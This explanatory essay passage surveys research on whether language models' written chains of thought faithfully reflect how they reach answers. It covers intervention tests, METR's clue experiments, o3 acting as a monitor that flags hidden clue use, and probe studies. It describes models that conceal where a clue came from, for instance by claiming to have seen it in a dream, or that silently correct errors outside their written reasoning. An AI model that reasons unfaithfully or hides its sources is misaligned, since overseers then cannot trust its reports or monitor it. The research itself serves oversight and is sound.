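Researchers can test whether a written reasoning step influences the model's answer by changing the step. If they replace "Texas" with "California" and the model then answers "Sacramento", the answer depended on the step and didn't just share its topic.

*RFEval* (2026) applies this idea to large reasoning models by inserting reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model whose answers follow its reasoning should then get the question wrong. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness in this sense was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. An accurate model's answers may therefore not depend on the reasoning it writes.

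The test is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may never have used that step, or it may have used it and then recalled the answer from memory once the step was gone. Similarly, a model that reads "Dallas is in California" might still answer "Austin" because it recognises the error.

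Sometimes a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation is visible in the text itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5 and 12. A model may write that the third side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The model corrected the error somewhere outside the written reasoning.

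A changed answer can also be misleading, because the edited reasoning may be so unlike the model's own that it disrupts the answer for unrelated reasons. The answer may also depend on the wrong part of the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures how much an answer relies on steps that don't logically support it. Models tended to be more uncertain when their answers relied more on such steps, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. This reliance was not consistently linked to whether the answer was right.

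The answer's dependence on the written steps is thus the better evidence that those steps helped produce it. But as Haiku's cosine example shows, dependence can't confirm that the steps accurately reflect how the model arrived at them.

### Do models have to write down hard reasoning?

The main counterargument is that unfaithful reasoning appears mostly on problems that models can solve without writing anything. If a problem needs more steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, and its answer has to depend on them. On this view, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to Levy and colleagues, a chain of thought is best seen as part of the model's working state, stored outside the network, rather than as a message to the reader.

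METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for this. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they couldn't solve unaided, with a clue to the answer, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue.

Earlier tests of this kind used clues that stated the answer. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required doing a calculation or solving a small puzzle. It measured the probability each model gave to a clue's answer when the model had to respond immediately. If the probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning for that model.

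Among 21,272 responses with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for working it out, and those may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that claims it saw the multiplication in a dream and then calculates 23 passes, because it shows the calculation. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. Models seem to write out the steps when they need them to reach the answer, but this need doesn't make them disclose where the problem came from.

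The written reasoning may be enough for many purposes. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the response, without the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These figures may somewhat overstate o3's accuracy, because the responses with clues came from problems the models always failed without help, and the others came from problems they could sometimes solve. This means o3 may partly have recognised failed attempts at the mathematics. METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which could have led them to mention the clues more often.

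The larger difficulty is that whether a model needs to write down a step depends on what it can do without writing, and newer models can do more. The best of them answer far more two-hop questions immediately than GPT-4 did, so they can often leave out a step that GPT-4 had to write. METR's classification of clues holds only for the models it tested, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new one.

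*Reasoning Theater* shows the same shift within one model family. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues used a probe to predict each model's eventual answer. The probe succeeded early in the reasoning of the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), but in the smallest version (1.5 billion) it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The smaller models learned from the large one's outputs and differ from it in more than size, but the trend fits the argument that a strong model can write out reasoning it doesn't need on a question where a weak model does need it.

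Filler tokens can also improve answers, so a model that needs more tokens may not need them to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues add that models trained on random or corrupted steps can do about as well as models trained on correct ones. But filler adds no layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps still has to pass through tokens that carry information. METR points out that people won't necessarily be able to read that information.

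The argument from necessity still applies to long problems, since even GPT-6 Astra mostly failed on the longest of Subramani's chains when it had to answer at once. But a model that can follow three or four hops internally doesn't need to write each one, so its text could contain every result that the later computation depends on and still skip most of the reasoning between them. The argument gives no reason to trust the written steps on a question as short as the one about Dallas, which Haiku answered at once in 2024.
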